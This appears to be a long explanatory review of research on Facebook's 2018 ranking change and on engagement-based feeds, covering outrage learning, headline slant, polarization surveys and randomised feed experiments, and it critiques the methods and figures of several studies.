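Zaman and colleagues interpret the 2018 result as filtering, in which Facebook removed many dull, non-political posts from view while political posts stayed visible because people like to argue about politics. But the data come from pages rather than feeds, and a demoted post stays on the page that published it even though fewer people see it. Ranking alone therefore can't have filtered this dataset. If non-political posts became scarcer in it, the most likely direct reason is that pages published fewer of them.

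A recipe page that lost most of its audience in 2018 might have stopped posting. Political pages may have carried on because their posts still drew comments, or because they wanted to persuade people. The political share of posts would then rise without anyone writing an angrier post. This would be a supply response, though not the one the Polish party described. The filtering account could also be true of feeds, but testing it would require data on what people saw. Meta's reports for 2021 and 2022 indicate that the pages and groups people followed supplied only 30 to 40% of what appeared in their feeds.

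The forecast may also be unreliable, because the method needs comparison series that the ranking change didn't affect, and one of those the researchers list is overall activity. If their interpretation is right, the change reduced overall activity on these pages. A model that relied on overall activity would then forecast too few political posts, which could hide a real fall in political posting.

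Elections are another problem, because a model with weekly and yearly cycles cannot represent a four-year cycle. The extra political posts in the year after June 2016 are what one would expect in a presidential election year. The first year of MSI included the midterms, and the four-year window included the pandemic and another presidential election.

The windows also overlap, and this may explain the slow rise after 2016. Four years from June 2016 is 48 months, of which about 29 came after the MSI launch. If the 2016 change did nothing to the political share and MSI raised it by 15.5%, the average over the whole window would be:

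15.5% × 29 ÷ 48 = 9.4%

That is very close to the reported 9.1%. The late effect of the 2016 change could therefore be the 2018 effect counted again. If so, the contrast between the two changes is real, but the 2016 change didn't make pages more political in the long run. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe their results as evidence of direction, not precise estimates.

The main estimates pool all pages, so they don't show which ones posted less. Pages that weren't about politics published 31% of the political posts in the sample, and news pages published another 44%, so the overall share of political posts could have risen because individual pages became more political or because non-political pages posted less. News organisations probably didn't cut back, since Talaga and colleagues found that the 40 outlets they studied kept posting through the much larger loss of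 engagement after 2021. Hobby, entertainment and community pages are more likely to have posted less.

### How feedback teaches outrage

People who post can learn what works without reading a company announcement. Psychologists often describe this with a simple rule for reward learning, in which a person keeps an estimate of what each kind of post will earn and corrects it after every result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

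The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the latest result counts. An invented party expects 100 shares from either an attack or a policy post, and divides its posts in proportion to the shares it expects each kind to get. The ranking then changes, so that attacks get 160 shares and policy posts get 40. With α at 0.1, one post of each kind moves the estimates to 106 and 94, and attacks make up 53% of the next posts. That share rises to 62% after five rounds, 70% after ten and 76% after twenty. It gradually settles at 80%, although the reward changed in a day.

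*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that outrage spreads this way. They analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and found that users who got positive feedback for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Experiments with 240 people supported this. Users also copied the norms around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, feedback influenced them less. A new reward for outrage might therefore change moderate communities more than extreme ones.

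*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found the same kind of learning in four large online datasets, and an experiment showed that changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting. This evidence supports the learning rule, but it concerns when people post, not how angry they are.

What people learn also depends on which reactions they can see. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) compared simulated people who learned only from likes with others who also saw dislikes. Opinions were generally more extreme when dislikes were hidden. Twitter data and several online experiments supported the model's main assumptions and predictions. Suppose 30 readers like an extreme post and 60 dislike it, while 20 like a moderate post and 5 dislike it. Someone who sees only likes will conclude that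 the extreme post did better. MSI had a stronger version of this flaw, because a critical comment added points to the post.

Most of this research concerns ordinary users. Parties and publishers have staff who study the figures and can deliberately change what they post, as the Spanish parties said they did, so they could adapt much faster than the learning rule would predict.

Clementson (2026) builds on this mechanism in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, arguing that people who post also learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. Most experiments test whether a ranked feed changes its reader's beliefs, so short ones could find little persuasion even as the supply of information got worse. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, using a model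 of supply and demand on social media to argue that audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect". This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effects on a common scale.

Munger's claim is also about audiences, and readers rewarded sensational headlines long before feeds existed. To attribute a change in what publishers and parties post to a ranking change, researchers need to separate what the audience wants from what the platform promotes.

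### Two headlines for the same article

Newspapers allow a cleaner test, because editors often write one headline for print and another for the web. Facebook's ranking affects the reach of the online headline but not the printed one. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) compared the two at eleven major American newspapers, measuring each headline's slant by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress were more likely to use its phrases.

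The test centres on 19 July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in users' feeds. If newspapers had been slanting their online headlines to please the ranking, they now had less reason to bother. Shen fitted this equation to 3,202 posts from three weeks before and after the date:

gap = newspaper + day + b0 × print slant + b1 × after × print slant

The gap is the size of the difference in slant between a story's online and print headlines. "Print slant" is how strongly the print headline is slanted in either direction, which Shen uses as a sign of how political the story is. Before the announcement, the gap was 0.71 points larger for each extra point of print slant (b0). Afterwards this figure fell by 0.30 (b1), or about 43%, so the online headlines of political stories had moved closer to the print ones. The same test on dates without an announcement found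 no effect.

Views per post fell by 27% around the announcement, while the share of viewers who engaged barely changed. This suggests that Facebook was showing the posts to fewer people and readers' tastes hadn't changed. The newspapers didn't post less often, and the emotional tone of their headlines stayed the same. But they changed their political wording within weeks, which looks more like an editorial decision than slow learning from feedback.

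However, the measure of slant is crude. In one of Shen's examples, a New York Times headline scored as strongly Democratic online, where it said "Repeal the Affordable Care Act", and neutral in print, where it said "Dismantling the Care Act". Few readers would see that difference as partisan. The sample of eleven newspapers is also small for estimating the margin of error.

Online headlines could match print more closely without becoming more moderate. In another of Shen's regressions, the online headlines of stories with slanted print headlines became more slanted after the announcement, relative to those of other stories, as would happen if editors copied the print headlines. The result therefore shows more clearly that editors responded to Facebook than that they toned down their headlines.

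Shen also estimates that removing the ranking's bias toward slant would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. Unlike the main comparison, this estimate comes from simulations in a model of readers, newspapers and the algorithm, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

No one has published a comparable test for the January 2018 change, but a study of earlier changes suggests that publishers' responses to a ranking change needn't be harmful. Facebook changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to promote high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions and found that the newspapers posted about 30% more news on substantive political issues after the changes. The increase was balanced across the parties, except that the Left Party, which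 newspapers had previously underrepresented on Facebook, gained more than the others. As a result, each newspaper's posts covered a wider range of political viewpoints.

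## Did Facebook's 2018 change make people's politics more extreme?

Angrier posts and headlines need not change anyone's politics, because readers can ignore them, dislike them or already agree with them. The most direct test of whether the MSI change affected attitudes is *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025). The researchers built a mathematical model of how rewarding likes and shares could push people apart, then looked for the predicted effect in surveys. In both Italy and the United States, people in the group they treated as more exposed to Facebook became a few percentage points more likely to describe their politics as non-moderate after January 2018, relative to a comparison group. It is much less clear that Facebook's ranking caused this.

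### A model of ranking by likes and shares

In the model, people look for news about a question that has a true answer, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each person starts with a rough idea of the answer. Both these ideas and the claims in the news items follow bell curves centred on the truth, so moderate people and accurate items are the most common.

People arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of items and click on one. Before clicking, they can tell only which side an item is on, as they might from a headline. Most prefer items from their own side, and items higher in the list are more likely to be clicked. After reading the item, some people like or share it if its claim is close to their own view. People with more extreme views are more likely to like or share.

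The platform then updates the item's popularity, which sets its place in the list for the next person:

click only: popularity rises by 1

click plus a like or share: popularity rises by 1 + η

The parameter η (eta) is the extra weight on a like or share, so at η = 0 the platform ranks by clicks alone. Germano and colleagues treat the MSI change as a large increase in η because it gave far more points to active responses.

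In an invented example, a moderate article has 100 clicks and 2 shares, and an extreme one has 60 clicks and 12 shares. Popularity is clicks plus η times shares, so the articles score 100 + 2η and 60 + 12η. With η at 0, the moderate article leads by 100 to 60. With η at 4 they tie at 108, and with η at 30 the extreme article leads by 420 to 160. The extreme article now ranks higher, so it gets more clicks from everyone, including moderates who would never share it. Some of the new readers have extreme views and share it too, which keeps it near the top.

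After many rounds, the clicks settle into a pattern that is approximately:

clicks on a kind of item ∝ number of such items × (1 + η × how often people share them)

When η is small, clicks follow the supply of news, most of which is close to the truth, but when η is large, they follow the pattern of sharing, which has a peak on each side of the truth and a dip between them.

Germano and colleagues prove that engagement, polarization and misinformation all rise with η. Polarization here means the gap between the average item that people on the right click on and the average for people on the left. Misinformation is the average distance between the items people click on and the truth. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarization from 1.8 to 2.8 and misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6.

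Two articles can swap places at a particular weight, as in the example, but different pairs swap at different weights, so the model's averages change smoothly, with no tipping point. An abrupt effect would therefore require an abrupt change in the weights.

In this model, the harm comes from combining the reward with unequal sharing. If everyone is equally likely to share, most shares go to accurate items, because most people are close to the truth, and a larger η moves those items up. In the simulations, polarization then fell from 1.8 to 1.3 and misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7, while engagement still rose.

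Germano and colleagues cite Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who studied more than 10 million American Facebook users and found that shares of political and other serious news were concentrated at the ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment were not. The same weights could therefore damage political news and improve the ranking of recipes. A platform that maximizes only engagement would choose a large η for both. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing likes and shares to discourage this, perhaps only on subjects such as politics and health, since their reasoning implies that taxing every like would be a mistake.

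The misinformation result also depends on the truth lying near the midpoint between the two sides. Germano and colleagues show in an appendix that if the truth lies far to one side, the people closest to it count as extreme and share the most, so a larger η can bring readers closer to the truth. The main result therefore applies better to disputes in which both sides exaggerate than to those in which one side is right.

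MSI also discounted interactions between strangers, which Germano and colleagues interpret as more personalization. In their model, more personalization makes each side's ranking depend more on that side's own clicks and shares. This increases polarization even if everyone is equally likely to share, but has little effect on misinformation. A rise in polarization after 2018 would therefore not be enough to identify which part of the MSI change was responsible.

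### Do people share and click this way?

The model assumes that people are much more willing to share the further they are from the middle. Even in the mildest version of its formula, someone exactly in the middle never shares, someone one standard deviation away is willing to share 39% of the time, and someone two standard deviations away is willing to 86% of the time.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, found a much shallower pattern in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). They showed political news to 432 Americans and asked each whether they would like or share the article they had clicked on. Participants on the far left said yes about 50% of the time and those on the far right 47%, compared with between 30% and 40% for everyone else.

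They then tested the whole feedback loop on another 1,534 people. For each of four subjects (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants chose one of ten articles about the same event. Their choices changed the list that later participants saw. One version ranked articles by clicks alone and used the same ranking for everyone. The other added 100 points for a like or share and ranked articles separately for the left, centre and right.

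Under the second version, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly. Centrist articles ranked lower in the partisan lists, with an average position of 3.9 in the left's list and 5.5 in the right's, compared with 2.4 in the shared list.

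This is good evidence that the loop can work with real people, even though their sharing habits differ less than the model assumes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding engagement, because D'Ignazi and colleagues changed the reward and the personalization together, and personalization had the stronger effect in their simulations. Participants also had to pick a political article, whereas Facebook users can skip politics altogether. And clicking on an extreme article doesn't show that the reader agreed with it.

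Fraxanet and colleagues found that extreme users on Facebook left more comments and angry reactions than other users, but the difference was weakest for shares. Germano and colleagues emphasise the extra weight that MSI gave to shares. If their mechanism did operate on Facebook, the weight on comments probably mattered more.

### What the Italian surveys found

Germano and colleagues took their main evidence from Polimetro, a regular survey of Italian adults by the polling company Ipsos. They used 26,558 interviews from June 2017 to June 2018. Ipsos didn't ask about Facebook, so they compared people who named the internet as a main source for forming political opinions with people who didn't. Their difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the internet group minus the change in the other group.

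They adjusted for age, education, occupation, religiosity and other characteristics, and allowed the influence of each to change in January 2018. In the strictest version, they also compared people within the same region and survey round, which removes the effect of any shock that affected everyone in a region equally.

Before the change, 36% of respondents described their politics as non-moderate. In the strictest version of the analysis, this share rose by 4.6 percentage points more in the internet group than among the others (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 7.9 points), or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

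The "non-moderate" category includes people who called themselves simply "left" or "right" as well as those on the extreme left or right, while "centre-left" and "centre-right" count as moderate. Someone who moved from "centre-right" to "right" would therefore add to the increase. The surveys can't show such individual shifts, because the analysis compares people interviewed before the change with people interviewed after it.

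The two groups showed no significant difference in the months before the January 2018 update, which supports the comparison. The gap became significant only from the third month after the update. Germano and colleagues suggest that changes in what people read take time to affect their politics.

A delayed effect is plausible, but the delay doesn't come from the feedback loop. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, the ranking settled after 200 to 300 clicks, which a popular Facebook post can attract in minutes. The delay would have to come from something outside the model. Facebook introduced the change gradually, publishers and parties may have needed time to adapt, and readers may have needed repeated exposure.

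### A misplaced decimal point

Germano and colleagues also estimated the effect on affective polarization, using 14,837 of the interviews. Ipsos had asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each party. The researchers treated these ratings as a measure of sympathy and calculated how widely each person's ratings varied, giving larger parties more weight. Someone who rates every party 5 scores zero, while someone who rates one party 10 and the rest 0 scores much higher.

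The internet group's score rose by 0.067 more than the others' in the strictest version. The text of the paper describes this as about 0.9 of a standard deviation, which would be an enormous effect. But the standard deviation in the same table is 0.57, so the correct figure is:

0.067 ÷ 0.57 = 0.12

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of a line of 100 people by about five places, while an effect of 0.9 would move them by more than thirty. An earlier version of the paper, *Crowding Out the Truth?* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2022), has the same kind of error. It gives the effect on affective polarization as 1.2 standard deviations when the estimate works out at 0.12, and the effect on non-moderate politics as "around one" when the estimate works out at 0.11. The 2025 version corrects the figure for non-moderate politics to one eleventh of a standard deviation,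 but doesn't correct the one for affective polarization.

Even 0.12 is large for a ranking change, more than twice the 0.05 that participants in the 2024 industry workshop gave as the usual limit. However, their figure excludes any effect that spreads through the whole population.

How likely someone is to vote for a party is also a poor measure of hostility. As an election approaches, undecided people choose a party and rule out others, which raises their score even if they dislike nobody. In the simplest version of the analysis, the score rose by 0.126 among people who did not rely on the internet, and by 0.049 more than that among people who did. The rise in the first group was therefore more than two thirds as large as the rise in the second, as we would expect in an election year.

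### Facebook or the election?

Italy held a general election in March 2018, at about the same time as the gap in non-moderate politics became significant. The campaign may well have affected the two groups differently, because people who follow politics online see a different campaign from those who follow it on television. The Five Star Movement, which had grown out of a blog, and the right-wing League both made large gains. People who followed the League online might have begun to call themselves "right" instead of "centre-right" even if Facebook had not changed its ranking.

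The campaign may also have changed who was in each group. If committed supporters started looking for political news online in early 2018, the internet group would have become less moderate without anyone's opinions changing. Adjusting for age and education wouldn't correct this, because the new arrivals would differ from the rest of the group in how strongly they felt about politics.

Germano and colleagues offer several replies. Their strictest comparison removes any general rise in political feeling within each region. They also repeated the analysis without the interviews from January to March 2018, and the estimates rose from 4.6 to 5.0 points for non-moderate politics and from 0.067 to 0.080 for affective polarization.

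This check is less reassuring than it looks. The campaign's effects could remain in the data even without those months, since someone who moved to the right during the campaign may still be there in April. Dropping the months also removes most of the period before the effect appeared, so the average should rise whatever the cause. The researchers also extended the data to December 2018, so the two estimates cover different periods both before and after the election.

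Their other reply is that MSI may have amplified false or divisive stories during the campaign. The election would then be part of how the ranking affected people rather than a rival explanation. This could well be true, but data from one country with one election can't show it. The same comparison in a country with no national vote in 2018 would be much more informative.

### Who was exposed to Facebook?

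Using the internet as a stand-in for Facebook makes the Italian result harder to interpret. At the time, about 60% of Italians and almost 80% of Italian internet users were on Facebook, far more than on Instagram or Twitter. Most of the internet group probably used it, but many people in the comparison group must have too, even if they formed their political opinions elsewhere.

Suppose that 80% of the internet group and 50% of the others were on Facebook, and that the ranking change affected every Facebook user equally. A 4.6-point difference between the groups would then require an effect on each user of:

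4.6 ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = 15 points

That would raise the share of non-moderates among Facebook users from 36% to about 51% within months, which is hard to believe. If only people in the internet group read about politics on Facebook, the effect would be 4.6 ÷ 0.80 = 6 points, which is more reasonable. The true effect is presumably between these two estimates, but the larger the implied effect, the more likely it is that something other than Facebook contributed.

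Germano and colleagues argue the opposite, that their estimate may be too low. If newspapers and television picked up stories that spread on Facebook, the change would also have affected people who didn't use the site. The comparison group would then have become more extreme too, and the gap between the groups would understate the total effect. This is a fair argument if Facebook caused the gap, but it isn't evidence that Facebook did.

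MSI was also one of several ranking changes that winter. Talaga and colleagues list measures against engagement bait on 18 December 2017 and changes in favour of trusted news sources on 19 January 2018 and local news in March. The surveys can't separate MSI's effect from that of the whole package. Some of the other changes were meant to improve the quality of news, so MSI's own effect could have been larger than the combined effect.

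### Facebook users in the United States

The American data avoid one of these problems because the Pew Research Center asked people which social media they used. Germano and colleagues used 11,234 responses from six surveys to compare Facebook users with users of other platforms. They counted people as non-moderate only if they called themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative". This definition is stricter than the Italian one and covered 19% of respondents before the change.

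The share of non-moderates rose by 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points more among Facebook users than among the others, depending on which factors the analysis adjusted for. The lowest of the four estimates is not significant even at the 10% level. The two highest, which adjust for differences between survey rounds, are significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Extra rise in the exposed group | Level before the change | Rise in standard deviations |
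|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, non-moderate politics | 4.6 points | 36% | 0.10 |
| Italy, affective polarization | 0.067 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| United States, very liberal or very conservative | 4.4 to 7.3 points | 19% | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The similar results from two countries with different comparison groups are the best argument that the ranking change had a real effect. The United States had no national election in the spring of 2018, so the Italian vote can't explain both results.

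Still, the timing of the American surveys is a serious weakness. Pew asked the necessary questions in January 2016, July 2016 and August 2017, before the ranking change, and in May 2018, July 2018 and July 2019, after it. Two of the three earlier surveys came before Donald Trump's election, and all three later ones came during his presidency. If his presidency affected Facebook users differently from other people, the estimated effect of MSI would include part of that difference. Only the August 2017 survey covers both groups after he took office but before the ranking changed.

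Germano and colleagues checked a shorter period, from July 2016 to July 2018, and found a larger increase of 8.4 to 8.9 points. This reduces the risk that slow changes explain the result. But it leaves only two surveys before Facebook's change, one before Trump's election and one after, which is too few to tell whether the groups had been moving in parallel.

Facebook users started out more moderate than the comparison group. In the strictest version of the analysis, they were 5 points less likely to be very liberal or very conservative before January 2018, and about 2 points more likely afterwards. Facebook may have radicalised some of them. Alternatively, moderate people may have left Facebook, for instance after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal of March 2018, or people with strong views may have left the other platforms. The published analysis compares groups, but Pew's surveys draw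 on a standing panel, so researchers could test these explanations by following the same people over time.

The news that people read on Facebook also shows no lasting divergence. The gap Fraxanet and colleagues measured between liberals' and conservatives' news sites widened for a time in 2018, then shrank again. If more extreme reading had made Facebook users more extreme, we would expect the effect to be weakening by Pew's July 2019 survey. The smaller estimates over the longer period are consistent with that, though the margins of error are too wide to confirm it.

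### Polarization that began before social media

Facebook's spokesperson was right that partisan divisions in the United States are older than the company. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* measures how much more warmly people rate their own party than other parties, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average American gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

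Evidence from other countries also counts against social media as the main cause. Of the twelve rich democracies in the comparison, which did not include Italy, six became more polarized over about four decades and six became less so, although online news spread in all of them. Trends in the share of people getting news online were weakly or negatively related to trends in polarization. Rising polarization was most strongly associated with growing divisions between party elites and a growing nonwhite share of the population. But twelve countries are too few to separate these explanations, and polarization since 2000 has risen in every country except Britain and Germany, which is more consistent with social media playing a role.

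According to Brown University (2017), the same three economists had earlier found that polarization in the United States grew most between 1996 and 2016 in the demographic groups least likely to use the internet. If the internet were the main driver, one would expect the reverse.

The long-run evidence is a weaker objection to Germano and colleagues' result, because any trend shared by Facebook users and other people cancels out when the two groups are compared. If people who use the internet less were polarizing faster, as they were in the United States before 2016, the comparison would tend to understate the effect of the ranking. The long-run trend could explain the result only if people who use the internet more had begun to polarize faster than those who use it less at about the time of the change.

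The trend is more useful for judging the size of the estimate. By Boxell and colleagues' measure, American affective polarization has risen by about a fortieth of a standard deviation a year. The Italian estimate of 0.12 standard deviations would mean that one company's ranking changes produced nearly five years of that growth in six months. The two studies measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But the American trend is the steepest of the twelve countries, and an effect this large is reason to suspect that the election contributed.

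Other research makes some effect of social media plausible. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that causal studies in established democracies have mostly found that using social media or the internet increases political polarization. Exceptions include a two-month experiment in which seeing news from the other side on Facebook reduced affective polarization. Most of this evidence concerns whether people use these services at all, and a platform could polarize its users equally before and after a ranking change.

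Germano and colleagues also have to explain why randomised trials of Facebook's feed before the 2020 American election found no significant change in attitudes. They suggest that three months was too short and that changing the feeds of a small fraction of users misses effects on everyone else. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their own Italian result, which appeared after about three months. Their explanation therefore depends mainly on the claim that changing the ranking for a whole country has effects that changing it for a few users cannot produce.

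## What do randomised experiments on feeds show?

The surveys from Italy and the United States compared people who had chosen different media, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning feeds at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, and they live through the same elections and scandals. If their attitudes then differ by more than chance would produce, the feed is the likely cause.

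An experiment needs many people to detect a small effect. For two groups of n people who each answer one survey, the smallest effect that the comparison will detect four times out of five is roughly:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

The smallest effect that an experiment with 1,000 people in each group can reliably detect is 0.125 standard deviations. According to the 2024 industry workshop, effects are usually no larger than 0.05, and detecting an effect of that size takes more than 6,000 people in each group. Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces the number required.

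### Facebook's own test of MSI

Facebook kept some users on the old ranking for six months after introducing MSI, then surveyed 100,000 people. General well-being did not differ between users on the old and new rankings, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite an internal document from 2018.

This is the most direct public evidence on how the 2018 change affected users, and the sample was large enough to detect small effects. If half of the respondents came from each group, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. If only 5,000 came from the holdout group, it could have detected an effect of about 0.04. So the change probably did not noticeably improve or damage well-being, although Zuckerberg had hoped for an improvement.

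Facebook's other results were similarly modest. In a 2018 test, MSI ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Large surveys found insignificant or barely significant effects on satisfaction with the News Feed, on its relevance, and on whether it showed people who mattered to the user. The last result is disappointing because Facebook had presented the change as a way to bring friends and family closer.

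Many users told Facebook in summer 2018 that their feeds had got worse. This is compatible with these results because those users were comparing their feeds with what they remembered, and people in the holdout group may have been just as unhappy.

The test does not establish the political effects, because people can become more hostile to the other party without feeling any worse. Like any holdout test, it also does not measure how publishers and parties respond.

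### Large changes to the feed, no detectable change in attitudes

The best-known experiments on politics took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and colleagues ran them with Meta's cooperation and published the results in 2023. One trial replaced the ranked feed with a roughly chronological one for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Of the posts people saw, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the normal ranking included quality filters.

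These changes in what people saw and did were large, but the trial found no measurable effect on polarization. Another trial removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less news from untrustworthy sources and less political news overall, but their political attitudes did not change significantly (Klepper, *'It's not simple'*, 2023). A third trial reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, again with no significant effect on polarization or extreme views.

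The trials are strong evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months has little effect on that person's politics. They are weaker evidence about the 2018 change, because the participants who kept the normal feed in 2020 did not have the 2018 ranking. Facebook had removed downstream MSI for political and health posts in spring 2020 and was cutting the points for angry reactions.

A chronological feed removes the helpful parts of a ranking along with the harmful ones. If Facebook's ranking promoted outrage but its filters suppressed junk, switching off both could leave attitudes roughly unchanged. The reshare trial specifically removed the kind of post that downstream MSI had promoted, so it is more direct evidence against a large effect on individual readers.

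The researchers acknowledged that an experiment lasting a few months can't measure the effects that years of ranked feeds may have had, and that people also get news from television, radio and conversation. David Lazer, who worked on all four papers published that July, thought the algorithms mostly make it easier for people "to do what they’re inclined to do".

### What ranking by engagement puts in the feed

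The 2020 trials tested whole feeds against simpler alternatives. Other researchers have looked more closely at which posts engagement ranking selects, starting with the 2023 Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. The audit's figures compare two sets of tweets rated by the same people, because the study did not change anyone's feed.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets, in standard deviations |
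|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The effect on readers' view of the other side is more than three times 0.05, a size that effects in trials rarely exceed. But it reflects how people felt just after reading a tweet, and Milli and colleagues warn that such feelings may not last.

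The alternative ranking, based on what users said they wanted, reduced hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as under engagement ranking, and readers thought no better of their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without filling the timeline with tweets from the reader's own side.

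Researchers could run an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, because outsiders can build their own feeds there. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of the most extreme and prolific users. According to the peer review file for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the journal Nature reviewed the plan before the study began, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

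The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The type of ranking was the same throughout, so the election and its aftermath probably caused most of that increase. A ranking can therefore start to promote much more outrage when people post or react differently, even if its objective hasn't changed.

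People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently, at least within two months. Participants with the third feed saw less toxic content and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so these effects may differ in size on other platforms.

### Is the "ragebait" study an experiment?

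Epstein told 404 Media that the audit of X users' values, which Epstein and colleagues conducted, was observational. Headlines about it in August 2026, such as Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, made X's effect on its users sound well established. The researchers were comparing two existing feeds, although Engadget's statement that "it didn't take long" before participants saw things that angered them suggests that they watched feeds get worse.

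The audit can't show that seeing posts that clashed with users' values changed anyone's politics. The researchers call the weight on replies "the smoking gun" in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, but that is too strong because the mechanism still lacks a causal test.

A simpler explanation for much of the difference between the parties could be that X promoted right-leaning posts to everyone. Democrats would then see feeds that clashed with their values even if they never replied to anything. X was most likely to amplify the values of upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, which conservatives tend to emphasise, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

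*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) supports this possibility. The researchers ran 1,120 artificial accounts on X in 2024 and found that the "For You" feed contained 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content than the "Following" feed. "For You" amplified right-leaning content for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. It did not amplify left-leaning content even for left-leaning accounts, and it showed right-leaning accounts 17% less of it. The two explanations could both be right. X could separate them by lowering the reply weight for a random sample of users.

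### Does hostile content change how people see the other side?

Audits show that engagement ranking often selects hostile posts, but the 2020 trials found no effect from replacing the whole ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in Science in 2025) tested whether the hostile posts themselves have an effect by moving only those posts.

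The researchers wrote a browser extension that reordered each participant's "For You" feed on X before it appeared, so they didn't need X's permission. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

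Participants used an unaltered feed for three days, then began a week of treatment. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants. In the other, which had 529 participants, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
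| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Researchers recruited participants between 7 July and 14 August 2024, the same turbulent weeks that confounded the study of Musk's posts. The news matters much less in this experiment because it reached the treatment and control groups alike.

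The results are convincing about the direction of the effect, since removing hostile posts and adding them had opposite results. The sizes are uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in warmth the day after the study runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, adding 23% did as much as removing 91%. Posts that attack the other party may do more harm when they come from the reader's own side, or the match may be a coincidence.

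The changes in anger and sadness were no longer significant once the week was over, and nobody checked later whether the change in warmth lasted. Piccardi and colleagues included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened, so the average effect on all X users would presumably be smaller.

Neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. These results count against the idea that X must promote hostility to keep people active, although the experiments were too small to rule out minor losses in activity.

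### Six months on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique for much longer, altering the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. The team took three ideas for better rankings from a competition among researchers and added two of its own.

| Ranking | What it did | Users | Effect on polarization (standard deviations) |
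|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Left the feed alone | 2,729 | |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious and reasoned posts up | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved insults and outrage down | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | 1,391 | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | 1,433 | Not significant |
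| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | 1,444 | −0.044 |

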